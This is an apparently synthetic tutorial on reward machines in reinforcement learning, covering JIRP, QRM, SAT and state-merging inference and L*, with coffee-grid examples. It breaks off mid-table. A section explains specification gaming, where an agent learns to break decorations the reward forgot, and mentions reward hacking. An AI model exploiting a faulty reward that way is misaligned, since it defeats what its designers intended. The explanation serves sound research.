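# Checking an agent's observed rewards against a hypothesised reward specification

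## The intended objective, the implemented reward and the agent's hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. Usually the agent receives the rewards but can't see the rule that produces them. Some agents build an explicit model of that rule, act on it, and replace it when the rewards it predicts differ from the rewards they receive. This method can catch an agent's mistakes about how its environment assigns rewards. Whether it can also catch a designer's mistakes about what to reward is a separate question, which is easy to overlook because researchers use the word "misspecification" for both kinds of mistake.

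### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in a state *s* and chooses an action *a*. It then moves to a new state *s′*, with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and receives a real-valued reward *r* from the environment. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. An episode is one run from the start state until the task ends or the run reaches a step limit.

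The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return, and the same reward on the tenth step adds about 0.387, so a shorter route to the same reward gives a higher return.

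Most of the agents discussed here use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate for that state and action a fraction of the way towards *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

The table has one row per state, so it works only if the state includes everything the reward depends on. Researchers call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the latest step. Many everyday tasks have rewards that also depend on earlier steps.

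### A reward that depends on the past

The usual example comes from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents a small office, and its state is the cell it stands on. One cell holds a coffee machine and another is the office. In the simplest version of the task, the agent has to fetch coffee and then go to the office. It receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step.

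Stepping into the office therefore gives a reward of 1 on some occasions and 0 on others, although the agent's position is the same each time. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short route where this causes a problem. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left to reach it, steps back to the right, and goes down twice into the office. It must go left the first time it is on the starting cell and down the second time. A policy that makes one fixed choice per cell, based only on position, cannot follow this route. It either heads for the office without coffee or keeps turning back to the coffee machine.

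*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a similar failure in a robot that should bring coffee only when someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot may learn never to make coffee, or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. Adding the missing fact to the state, in this case that an order is outstanding, fixes the problem. Such an addition exists in all but pathological cases, as Gaon and Brafman point out, but it is difficult to know which fact to add.

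### Labels, traces and reward machines

Reward machines supply that memory in a standard form. They take labels as input, rather than the agent's position. A label is the set of high-level events that a detector, called the labelling function, reports for one step. In the coffee task the events that matter are "coffee" and "office", and on most steps the label is the empty set. The short route above produces the labels {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) calls such a pair of sequences a trace.

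A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the labels one at a time and outputs a reward for each. In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, it has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. A transition function takes the current machine state and the label and returns the next machine state. An output function takes the same two inputs and returns a reward. For the coffee task three states are enough:

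| Machine state | Label | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v₀: no coffee yet (start) | contains "coffee" | 0 | v₁ |
| v₀ | anything else | 0 | v₀ |
| v₁: has coffee | contains "office" | 1 | v₂ |
| v₁ | anything else | 0 | v₁ |
| v₂: delivered | episode over | – | – |

Given the labels of the short route, this machine moves from v₀ to v₁, stays there for two steps, then moves to v₂, and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. If the agent walks into the office first, the machine stays in v₀ and outputs 0.

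The agent can now treat the pair of position and machine state as its state, so the reward again depends only on the latest step. The conflict at the starting cell disappears because the correct action there is left with v₀ and down with v₁, and Q-learning stores the two as separate entries.

Two different machines can describe the same task. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, allow for a grid where the coffee machine and the office share a cell. Their automaton treats a label containing both events as a delivery, whereas the machine in the table would only move to v₁. If the two places are in different cells, no run produces that label, so observed rewards cannot distinguish the two machines. Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if some possible run of the environment produces it. They note that machines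 for the same reward function must agree on attainable sequences but may differ on others. A machine that differs only on unattainable sequences is not wrong about any reward the agent could receive.

### From machines written by hand to machines inferred

In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote the reward machine by hand and gave it to the agent, so the agent did not have to discover it. They reasoned that a reward function is always a program somebody wrote, even for a robot in the physical world, so there is little reason to hide the code from the agent. The agent knew from the start that coffee delivery has two stages, and it could learn a separate table of Q-values for each machine state.

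Gaon and Brafman trace the formal model of history-dependent rewards to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. They observe that the methods for enlarging the state worked offline, with complete knowledge of the reward structure. A learning agent does not have this knowledge. Xu and colleagues raised the same objection to handwritten reward machines, calling the assumption that the agent knows the machine "unrealistic in many practical situations".

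In 2019 several groups dropped the assumption. Xu and colleagues had the agent infer a machine from episodes whose rewards contradicted its current one. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had the agent learn a new automaton whenever the current one did not correctly recognise a run's trace. Gaon and Brafman stored rewarded and unrewarded runs and passed them to existing algorithms for learning automata.

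*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by the Toronto group behind the original idea, studied agents that can see only the room they are in. In one environment, a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. A machine that gives 1 whenever the label shows that a cookie was eaten predicts every reward correctly, but it contains no information about where the cookie might be. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues therefore looked for machines that help predict what the agent will observe next. The agents considered here need only a machine that reproduces the rewards.

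### Three objects and the two gaps between them

The intended objective, U, is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The implemented reward, R, is the reward function the environment actually uses, and each value the agent receives from it is an observed reward. The hypothesis, H, is the agent's current explicit model of R. When a programmer gives the agent the machine that generates its rewards, H and R are identical by construction, so only R can be wrong. When the agent infers the machine instead, H may also differ from R.

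The coffee task can show both errors at once. The 2018 grid also contains decorations, which the agent breaks if it steps on them, and the machine in that paper pays for coffee only if the agent has broken none. Suppose that the designer wants exactly this but implements the simpler machine from the table above and forgets the decorations. Suppose also that the agent, early in its training, holds the hypothesis that reaching the office always pays 1. The total reward for three kinds of episode is then:

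| Episode | Wanted (U) | Paid (R) | Predicted (H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office without coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee, then office, nothing broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee, then office, decoration broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first episode, the agent expected 1 and received 0, so it has evidence that H is wrong and can look for a better machine. Suppose it finds the right one, so that H now equals R. In the third episode, the agent still predicts 1 and receives 1. If the way across the decoration is the shortest, discounting makes it the best route under R, and a competent agent will learn to break the decoration every time, with every reward matching its prediction. This is a small case of specification gaming, which means scoring high on the implemented reward while failing the intended objective. Further episodes can help the agent correct a wrong hypothesis, but if the implemented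 reward is wrong, they only make the agent better at collecting it.

These methods compare the agent's hypothesis H only with the implemented reward R, not with the intended objective U. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues does this in a single test, which runs H on the episode's labels and checks whether the output equals the sequence of observed rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that policies in general optimise the reward as implemented, whatever the designer had in mind, and recommends logging measures of real task performance separately from the training reward.

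Watching the agent is not enough to tell which kind of error is present, and bad behaviour can also have a cause that lies in neither gap. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching the subject, compares two versions of a small world with pits in it. In one version, falling into a pit gives a reward of 5, below the threshold of 7.774 at which doing so becomes the best plan, but the agent heads for the pit anyway because it has not learned well enough. In the other version, the reward is 20, which makes ending the episode in the nearest pit the optimal policy, and Q-learning found that policy in all ten runs. The behaviour looks the same in both versions, but the researchers could separate the cases because they had computed the optimal policy for each. They report that they first mistook the poorly trained agent for a case of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming.

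### What "misspecified" refers to

Work on AI safety mostly uses "misspecified" for a mismatch between R and U. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) a designer called Alice writes a reward with lava-free environments in mind, and the robot that maximises it drives through lava. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trains agents on each of nine deliberately faulty rewards and scores the agents by the intended reward. Some of the faulty rewards give the right considerations the wrong weights, and others measure a concept by the wrong quantity or over too narrow a domain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same distinction in its formal model, where one function represents the designer's preferences and the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates it.

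*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy the agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. Under that definition, a reward can leave something out without being misspecified, as long as the omission never changes what the agent does. In the coffee example, leaving the decorations out of the reward would not matter if the shortest route through the building avoided them.

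The setting in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) has no designer. A decision maker chooses among reward models from a fixed family, and "misspecified" means that no model in the family matches the rewards the environment actually produces. This is a mismatch between H and R that the decision maker cannot fix by revising its hypothesis, because the correct hypothesis is not among the candidates.

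The meaning of "true reward" shifts in the same way. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* uses it for R, and Xu and colleagues likewise call the machine that generates the rewards the true one. *Inverse Reward Design* uses it for U. A reader who confuses the two meanings could easily conclude that an agent that has recovered "the true reward" has learned what its designer wanted, when it has learned only how the environment assigns rewards. From here on, "reward misspecification" means a mismatch between R and U, and "wrong hypothesis" means a mismatch between H and R.

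## The loop step by step: act, compare, store, revise

In 2020, Xu and colleagues presented JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies) at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. The algorithm's pseudocode covers the whole loop in nine lines. The agent acts as if its current reward machine were correct, and the resulting episodes also serve as tests of that machine.

### The algorithm

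JIRP stores the hypothesis H, one table of Q-values for each state of H, and the sample X, which starts empty. Each episode goes as follows.

1. Act: run one episode, choosing each action from the table that belongs to H's current state and updating the tables after every step. Record the labels λ and the observed rewards ρ.
2. Compare: run H on λ and check whether its output, H(λ), equals ρ. If it does, keep H and start the next episode.
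3. Store: if it does not, add the trace (λ, ρ) to X.
4. Revise: infer a new H that reproduces every trace in X with as few states as possible.
5. Reset: create a fresh table for each state of the new H and start the next episode.

Step 2 compares the whole sequence of rewards, not their total. Suppose H gives a reward of 1 for picking up coffee and 0 for delivering it. On a successful delivery, H gets the total right but puts the 1 on the wrong step, so the trace counts as a counterexample. The test needs no extra steps in the environment, because the agent already has the labels and the rewards. However, it requires exact equality, so even a tiny random variation in a reward counts as a mismatch.

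The agent adds an episode to the sample X only if H predicts it incorrectly, though correctly predicted episodes still change the Q-values. Storing only mismatches keeps X small, which helps because finding a minimal machine is a hard computation. However, a new hypothesis can contradict an earlier episode that the agent didn't store because the hypothesis it held at the time predicted it correctly. The agent then has to encounter the same evidence again.

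### Observed and predicted rewards in one update

For step 1, JIRP uses Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues designed for agents that know the machine from the start. The agent is at position *s* and the machine is in state *v*. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest value in *v*'s table, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. The action *a* brings it to *s′*, the machine reads the label of that step and moves to *v′*, and the agent makes the usual Q-learning update, now with one table per machine state:

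Qᵥ(*s*, *a*) ← Qᵥ(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Qᵥ′(*s′*, *a′*) − Qᵥ(*s*, *a*)]

The fraction α is called the learning rate. QRM then repeats the calculation for every other machine state *u*. It looks up the reward and next state the machine would have produced if it had been in *u* when the label arrived, and uses them to update *u*'s table. Each step in the environment therefore produces one update for each machine state.

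*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains the benefit with an agent that walks into the office before it has any coffee. If the agent updated only the table for the current machine state, it would learn from this step only that it can't get coffee at the office. QRM also updates the "has coffee" table, using the reward of 1 that the machine would have given if the agent had been carrying coffee. By the time the agent finds coffee, it has already begun to learn the way to the office.

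Using experience from one machine state to update another state's table is sound because the agent's next position depends only on its current position and action, not on the machine's state. It can go wrong when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that an observation may then be possible in one machine state but impossible in another, and that using it to update a state where it could never occur biases that state's table.

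An agent that knows the true machine can take all these rewards from the machine. A JIRP agent has only its hypothesis, so Xu and colleagues changed one line of QRM:

| Table to update | Reward in the update | Next machine state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H's current state | observed reward | from H |
| Every other state of H | H's predicted reward | from H |

The agent can only predict the rewards for the other states, because the environment gives it one reward per step, for the history that actually happened.

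The change matters most at the beginning. Suppose H has one state and assigns a reward of 0 to everything. Under QRM's original rule, the agent would use a reward of 0 in every update, and Q-values that started at zero would stay at zero however often it delivered coffee. JIRP uses the observed reward for the current state, so the first delivery raises a Q-value at once.

### Three revisions in the coffee task

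A six-cell floor is enough to follow the loop through several revisions. It has two coffee machines and one office, and the agent starts at the bottom left.

| | Left column | Right column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | coffee machine | empty |
| Middle row | empty | office |
| Bottom row | start | coffee machine |

The agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. As before, delivering coffee gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. Each step has one of three labels: c on a coffee machine, o in the office, and blank elsewhere. The best route is right and then up, which delivers coffee in two steps. To keep the traces short, each one below stops at the first observed reward that doesn't match H, but JIRP stores the trace of the whole episode.

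Suppose the initial hypothesis, H₀, has one state and gives a reward of 0 for every label. The agent moves up, up again to the coffee machine, right, and down into the office. The labels are (blank, c, blank, o) and the rewards are (0, 0, 0, 1). H₀ predicts (0, 0, 0, 0), which misses the final reward, so the trace goes into the sample. A one-state hypothesis can still reproduce this trace if it gives 0 for blank, 0 for c and 1 for o. This new hypothesis, H₁, rewards every visit to the office, with or without coffee, because a single successful delivery contains no evidence that the coffee mattered.

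Next the agent goes up and then right, straight into the office. The trace is (blank, o) with rewards (0, 0), but H₁ predicts (0, 1). If the agent had taken this route while it still held H₀, the prediction would have been correct and JIRP would have stored nothing.

No one-state machine can fit both traces, because it would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1 for the label o. With two states, exactly two patterns fit, apart from details that neither trace covers. One is the correct machine, which starts in a state where the office gives a reward of 0 and moves on c to a state where the office gives 1. It doesn't need the separate "delivered" state of the earlier three-state machine, because the episode ends on delivery and no label follows.

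The other pattern ignores coffee and counts blank steps. It switches between an "even" and an "odd" state at each blank label, and it gives a reward of 1 at the office only in the "even" state. The first trace has two blank steps before the office and a reward of 1, and the other has one blank step and a reward of 0, so the counting machine fits both. It has as many states as the correct machine, so the preference for small machines does not decide between them. Suppose the inference step returns the counting machine as H₂.

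In a third trace, the agent bumps into the wall, goes right to the coffee machine and then up into the office. The labels are (blank, c, o), with one blank step, so H₂ predicts (0, 0, 0), but the observed rewards are (0, 0, 1). Only the correct pattern of the two fits all three traces, and H₃ follows it.

| Hypothesis | When the office pays 1 | Trace that refutes it | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
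| H₀ | never | blank, c, blank, o | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| H₁ | always | blank, o | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| H₂ | after an even number of blank steps | blank, c, o | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| H₃ | after a coffee pickup | none of the three | – | – |

H₃ may still be wrong about cases the three traces do not cover. None of them shows what follows a visit to the office without coffee. A version of H₃ that moves to the rewarding state after such a visit would fit all three traces, and it would predict a reward if the agent then stayed in the office for another step. The trace (blank, o, o), with rewards (0, 0, 0), would rule out this version.

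### How a wrong hypothesis misdirects learning

H₁ has only one state, so there are no other tables to update and its false prediction never enters a Q-value. The harm comes from the missing memory, as it does for an agent that knows only its position. Visits to the office with and without coffee update the same entry, whose value ends up between 0 and 1, depending on how often each occurs.

Under H₂, predicted rewards do enter the tables. Suppose the agent has just adopted H₂, all Q-values are zero, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent again goes up and then right into the office without coffee. H₂ is in its "odd" state and the observed reward is 0, so the "odd" entry for that last step stays at 0. The same update uses H₂'s predicted reward of 1 for the "even" state, so the "even" entry for that step rises to 0.5, even though the agent has never received that reward without coffee.

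Later updates carry the false value back to earlier moves. The next time the agent goes up from the start, the "odd" entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because H₂ would change from "odd" to "even" during the move. The next time the agent bumps into the wall at the start, the "even" entry for bumping rises to about 0.1. Unless the agent has learned the coffee route by then, bumping into the wall has the highest value at the start of an episode, so the agent plans to waste a step to make the number of blank steps even.

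Acting on this particular error leads the agent to correct it. When the agent carries out the plan, it produces the labels (blank, blank, o). H₂ predicts a final reward of 1 for these labels, but the agent receives 0, so the trace refutes H₂ just as (blank, c, o) did. In general, a hypothesis that predicts too much reward leads the agent to seek that reward and so find the evidence against the hypothesis.

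If a hypothesis predicts too little reward for a sequence of labels, it gives the agent no reason to try that sequence. H₂ predicts 0 for (blank, c, o), so the agent will find the reward there only through a random action or by some other accident. H₂ also predicts the reward for the best route correctly, because the labels (c, o) contain no blank steps and zero is an even number. Once the agent has learned this route, every reward on it matches the prediction, so the agent can behave perfectly while its hypothesis is wrong. It can then discover the mistake only through its occasional random actions.

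Errors in H can also affect the current state's table, even though the update uses the observed reward. The update adds the discounted value of the next machine state, and H determines which state that is. When the agent picks up coffee on the bottom row, the correct machine moves to "has coffee". H₂ stays in "even", so the agent adds a value from a table that mixes situations with and without coffee, and this estimate of future rewards may be wrong.

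### Revising in batches and keeping old Q-values

In its basic form, JIRP infers a new machine after every counterexample and then discards all its Q-values. Both steps add a lot of computation, and Xu and colleagues propose a change to address each. They prove that, under certain conditions, JIRP with both changes is still guaranteed to reach an optimal policy eventually.

The first change is to revise in batches. The agent puts new counterexamples in a separate set and checks it only every N episodes. If the set contains any counterexamples, the agent adds them to the sample and infers one new machine for all of them. Xu and colleagues used N = 100 in a driving task, and N = 30 in the office task and a task modelled on Minecraft.

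In the coffee example, revising after a batch of counterexamples can avoid one revision. Suppose the agent makes both deliveries, (blank, c, blank, o) and (blank, c, o), while it still holds H₀. Both traces contradict H₀ and go into the sample, and the smallest machine that fits them is again H₁. When a visit to the office without coffee refutes H₁, the sample already contains the trace that rules out a machine that counts blank steps, so the inference step goes directly to the correct pattern.

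The drawback is that the agent keeps learning under a hypothesis it has already refuted. In the office experiments an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a counterexample in the first episode of a batch could leave the agent with a wrong machine for another 29,000 steps. The conflicting updates accumulate during that time. In the "even" table of H₂, the entry for stepping into the office from the left moves towards 0 when the agent takes that step without coffee in the "even" state, and towards 1 when it takes it in the "odd" state.

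The other change is to carry Q-values over to the new machine. A state of the new machine is equivalent to a state of the old one if, starting from those states, the two machines give the same rewards for every possible sequence of labels. After each revision, the agent looks for an old equivalent of each new state and copies its Q-table if there is one. The remaining states get fresh tables.

Moving directly from H₁ to the correct machine illustrates this. Once the agent has coffee, the reward at the office is 1, which H₁ assigned to the office whether or not the agent had coffee. If the inferred machine stays in its "has coffee" state whatever label comes next, that state is equivalent to the single state of H₁ and inherits its table. The "no coffee" state has no equivalent in H₁, so the agent starts a new table for it. If the agent adopts H₂ in between, it can't reuse H₁'s table for the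 correct machine. Neither state of H₂ is equivalent to the state of H₁, so the agent discards H₁'s table when it adopts H₂, and JIRP compares each new machine only with the one immediately before it.

Xu and colleagues justify the transfer by proving that equivalent states have the same optimal Q-values. The theorem assumes that both machines encode the environment's rewards, which a refuted hypothesis does not, and the agent copies its current estimates, not the optimal values. In the example, H₁'s table includes the visit to the office that earned no reward, which lowers the value of a step that is rewarded once the agent has coffee. The copied table is therefore only a starting point. Q-learning can begin from arbitrary values, so bad entries slow learning but do not prevent the agent from reaching an optimal policy.

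JIRP still builds each machine from scratch, and Xu and colleagues list incremental inference, which would start from the previous machine, as future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) partly does this for environments with noisy rewards. After storing a counterexample, the agent first tries to keep its machine's structure and shift only the rewards it outputs. If that fails, it infers a new machine.

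### Searching for counterexamples and running into them

Researchers in program verification had used similar loops for years. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a programmer leaves gaps in a program and a synthesiser fills them so that the program works on a small set of inputs. A validation procedure then looks for an input on which the completed program fails, and the synthesiser's next attempt must handle that input correctly. In one case, the system found more than 1,024 constants for an encryption routine after analysing only 600 candidates. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) applies the idea to simplified models of a system. In its traffic light example, the model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The model allows the light to stay on "go" forever,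 but the real light always returns to red, so the counterexample is spurious and the method would refine the model to exclude it. In both methods, the verifier can search for a violation because it has a description of the system and a statement of what the system should do. Solar-Lezama's validation procedure can also establish that there is no violation, at least for inputs up to a fixed size. A JIRP agent has no description of the reward function to search. It must produce each counterexample by its own actions, and it cannot conclude from a long run of correct predictions that none is left.

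In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), including four of JIRP's seven authors, tried to make the agent less dependent on luck by letting it seek particular evidence for the inference step. The agent can ask whether the environment would give certain rewards for a certain sequence of labels, such as picking up coffee twice before going to the office. To find out, it trains a separate set of Q-tables on a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next label in the sequence occurs. If it hasn't produced the sequence after a set number of episodes (500 in the experiments), it provisionally records the answer as no, and it corrects the record if the sequence turns up later. To test the whole hypothesis, the agent still has to act on it until a prediction fails, as in JIRP.

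They compared this agent with JIRP on three office tasks. On one, the new agent reached an optimal policy after about 0.2 million steps on average, while JIRP had not reached one when training ended at 1 million. On another, the new agent took about 1.8 million steps, and JIRP had not reached an optimal policy when training ended at 2 million. On the third, both succeeded, the new agent after about 4.0 million steps and JIRP after about 4.5 million. According to the paper's introduction, the new agent converges at least "88.8% faster" than every competing method. That figure seems to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5, in which case the agent needed about 11% fewer steps than JIRP on the third task.

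## How a new hypothesis is computed from the disagreements

After a counterexample, the agent needs a new machine that reproduces every trace in the sample. JIRP looks for a minimal consistent machine, which has the fewest states among those that reproduce the sample. A tree with one branch per trace and the recorded rewards along each branch is always easy to build and would also be consistent, but it would predict nothing about other label sequences. Xu and colleagues call the search for a minimal machine an Occam's razor strategy, and their convergence proof depends on it.

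Inference from stored traces alone is called passive learning. In active learning, the agent also chooses which evidence to collect next.

### Why the smallest machine is hard to find

A machine needs a next state and a reward for every combination of state and label. In the six-cell coffee task, with three labels and two possible rewards, there are 8 one-state machines, 4,096 with two states, about 10 million with three and about 69 billion with four.

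Checking a single candidate is quick, because it only means running the machine on each trace, but finding one that fits can be slow. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether any machine with at most *k* states fits a given sample is NP-complete, which follows directly from a result on regular languages that Gold published in 1978. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

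The hard part is deciding which prefixes of the traces (traces cut off at some step) should leave the machine in the same state. Two prefixes can't share a state if the same label earned a different reward after each. In the coffee task, visiting the office earned 0 after (blank) and 1 after (blank, c, blank), so these two prefixes need different states. If two prefixes do share a state, they must still share one after the same label is added to both. Each decision therefore restricts later ones, and a bad choice may not cause a contradiction until many steps later.

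### Searching with a satisfiability solver

Programs called SAT solvers are good at problems of this kind. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or reports that there are none. Xu and colleagues propose using one to find the minimal machine, and Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, give the formulas in full. For a fixed number of states, there are three kinds of variable:

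- d(*p*, *l*, *q*) is true if the machine moves from state *p* to state *q* on label *l*.
- o(*p*, *l*, *r*) is true if the machine outputs reward *r* when it reads *l* in state *p*.
- x(*λ*, *q*) is true if the machine is in state *q* after reading the prefix *λ*.

The formula combines five constraints:

1. Every state has exactly one next state for each label.
2. Every state has exactly one reward for each label.
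3. The machine is in its start state before the first label.
4. If the machine is in *p* after some prefix and moves from *p* to *q* on the next label, it is in *q* after the longer prefix.
5. If the machine is in *p* when a trace continues with label *l* and reward *r*, then *p* outputs *r* on *l*.

The first two constraints ensure that the variables describe a proper machine, and the other three ensure that it reproduces the sample. The agent starts with *k* = 1 and adds a state each time the solver finds that no solution exists, so the first solution has the fewest possible states.

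When the agent needed H₂, it had stored two traces: (blank, c, blank, o) with rewards (0, 0, 0, 1), and (blank, o) with rewards (0, 0). No one-state machine fits them, because the fifth constraint would require the reward for o to be both 1 and 0, which the second constraint forbids. With two states, 32 of the 4,096 machines satisfy all the constraints. Sixteen of them switch state when the agent picks up coffee, and the other sixteen count blank steps. Within each group, the machines differ only in cells of the table that the traces never use.

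The formula doesn't favour any of the 32, so the solver may return any of them, including a machine that gives a reward of 1 for picking up coffee a second time. Neider and colleagues allow only rewards that occur in the sample, so the solver can't return a machine that outputs a reward the agent has never stored, such as 5.

In one office task that Xu and colleagues timed, the agent had to make four visits in a set order, two of them to the same place. Without help from a person, it inferred a machine about six times per run, and the median total inference time was 149 seconds on a laptop. This is manageable for a task with four stages, but they warn that the approach does not scale to large problems.

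### Merging states instead

A faster alternative, RPNI-RM, adapts an older algorithm, RPNI (Regular Positive Negative Inference). It starts with the tree that stores the sample's traces and shrinks it by merging states. After each merge, it also merges any other states that must now be the same, then checks whether the machine still reproduces every trace in the sample. If so, it keeps the merge. Otherwise, it undoes the merge and tries another pair.

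The tree for the two coffee traces has six states, one for the start and one for each different prefix. Suppose the algorithm considers shorter prefixes first.

1. It merges the start with the state after (blank). Blank steps now leave the machine where it is, and nothing contradicts the sample.
2. It tries to merge the state after (blank, c) with the start. Both recorded visits to the office would then begin in the same state, although one earned 0 and the other 1, so it undoes the merge.
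3. It merges the state after (blank, o) with the start, because nothing follows that visit in the sample.
4. It can't merge the state after (blank, c, blank) with the start, for the same reason as in step 2, but it can merge it with the state after (blank, c).
5. It merges the last state, after the delivery, with the start.

This leaves one state without coffee and one with coffee, which is the correct pattern. The result depended on the order of the merges. If the algorithm had first merged the start state with the state after (blank, c, blank), it could have ended up with the machine that counts blank steps.

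The new machine still lacks a transition, because neither trace shows an agent with coffee reading c again. RPNI-RM sends all missing transitions to an extra state whose output is fixed but arbitrary, so the finished machine has three states, although two are enough. If the fixed output is 0, an agent that reads c twice because it bumps into the wall at the coffee machine will predict no reward for delivering the coffee.

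The running time grows only polynomially with the total length of the stored traces. However, the agent's machine is no longer guaranteed to be minimal, so the proof that JIRP converges no longer applies. Gaon and Brafman explain that a mistaken merge of states can change the final automaton dramatically, and that earlier mistakes do more damage. They use an algorithm called EDSM, which tries to reduce this risk by preferring merges with more evidence in the sample.

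JIRP's 2019 experiments all used state merging, so the theorem in the same paper does not cover them, but the missing guarantee did little visible harm on these small tasks. In the driving task, a car must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and must not stop on priority roads. It receives a reward only if it reaches its destination without breaking these rules. Xu and colleagues report that JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other methods, one of which also kept a record of which labels had occurred, received almost no reward in up to two million steps. In a typical run, the final machine differed from the one that generated the rewards, but both gave the same rewards on every attainable label sequence.

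### Learning rules, and learning to predict observations

The SAT encoding treats each label as a separate symbol. Seven possible events give 128 labels, so what the agent learns about the label {office} does not carry over to {office, mail}. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by putting logical conditions on the transitions. The condition "office" then covers every label that contains the office, and "coffee and not office" covers every label that contains coffee but not the office.

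ISA uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a set of logical rules that explains given examples. The search program, ILASP, receives the traces, general rules for how an automaton reads a trace, and the transition rules it may use. It searches for a minimal set of transition rules that classifies every trace correctly. ISA also guarantees that the automaton has the fewest possible states. To save time, it skips automata that differ from another candidate only in their state names.

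The traces contain labels but no reward sequence. ISA sorts them by whether they reached the goal, reached a dead end such as a broken decoration, or were unfinished. The automaton must end in its accepting state for the first kind, in its rejecting state for the second, and in neither for the third. An agent that breaks a decoration and one that runs out of time both earn 0 at every step, so a reward machine could treat the two episodes alike, but ISA must separate them. ISA can't represent a task with several different reward values in the same way. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that, on the tasks ISA was built for, agents with learned automata earned about as much reward on average as agents with handwritten ones.

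In the cookie environment, a machine with one state is enough to predict the rewards, but Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted a machine whose state records where the cookie might be. For each machine state and current label, they collect the set of labels that came next in the traces. Their method minimises the sum, over all steps of all traces, of the logarithm of the size of this set. Suppose the agent has pressed the button and is now in the hallway, from which it can enter any room. If the machine's state doesn't record where the cookie is, the set includes the red and blue rooms, each with and without a cookie. If the state records that the cookie is in the red room, the set excludes the red room without a cookie and the blue room with one, so the step adds less to the sum. The best machine for this environment has four states.

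Adding states can never make the best possible score worse, so Toro Icarte and colleagues limited the number of states, to ten in their experiments. Their search starts from a random machine, then repeatedly tries every change to a single transition and moves to the best result. It keeps a list of earlier machines to avoid going back to them. With a million recorded steps and 62 parallel processes, the search took less than 2.5 minutes.

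The agent chooses the structure of these machines without using the rewards. It adds them afterwards by averaging the rewards it observed for each state and label, and it looks for a new machine when an unexpected label appears, not when a reward differs from its prediction. The method therefore suits agents that need memory to act well, but unlike JIRP, it does not check the observed rewards against the machine's predictions.

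### Angluin's L*: learning by asking questions

The methods above use whatever traces the agent has. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, instead assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a particular sequence belongs to the set that the automaton should accept. For an equivalence query, the teacher is given a complete automaton and either confirms that it is correct or supplies a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

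A smaller coffee task shows how L* uses the answers. The only labels are c and o, and the agent keeps its coffee, so every visit to the office after the first pickup earns a reward of 1. The automaton should accept the sequences whose last step earns a reward.

The learner starts with the empty sequence and asks about c and o. None of these sequences earns a reward, so its first hypothesis has one state and never accepts. The teacher answers with the counterexample (c, o). The learner records this sequence and its prefix c, then asks about each of them extended by one label.

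At this point, the empty sequence and c look the same, because neither earns a reward. But adding o to the first gives no reward, and adding o to the second gives one. They must therefore be different states, and the learner adds a column for "followed by o" to tell them apart. The result is called an observation table:

| Sequence | Reward on last step | Reward if followed by o |
| --- | --- | --- |
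| empty | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| c, o | 1 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 |
| c, c | 0 | 1 |
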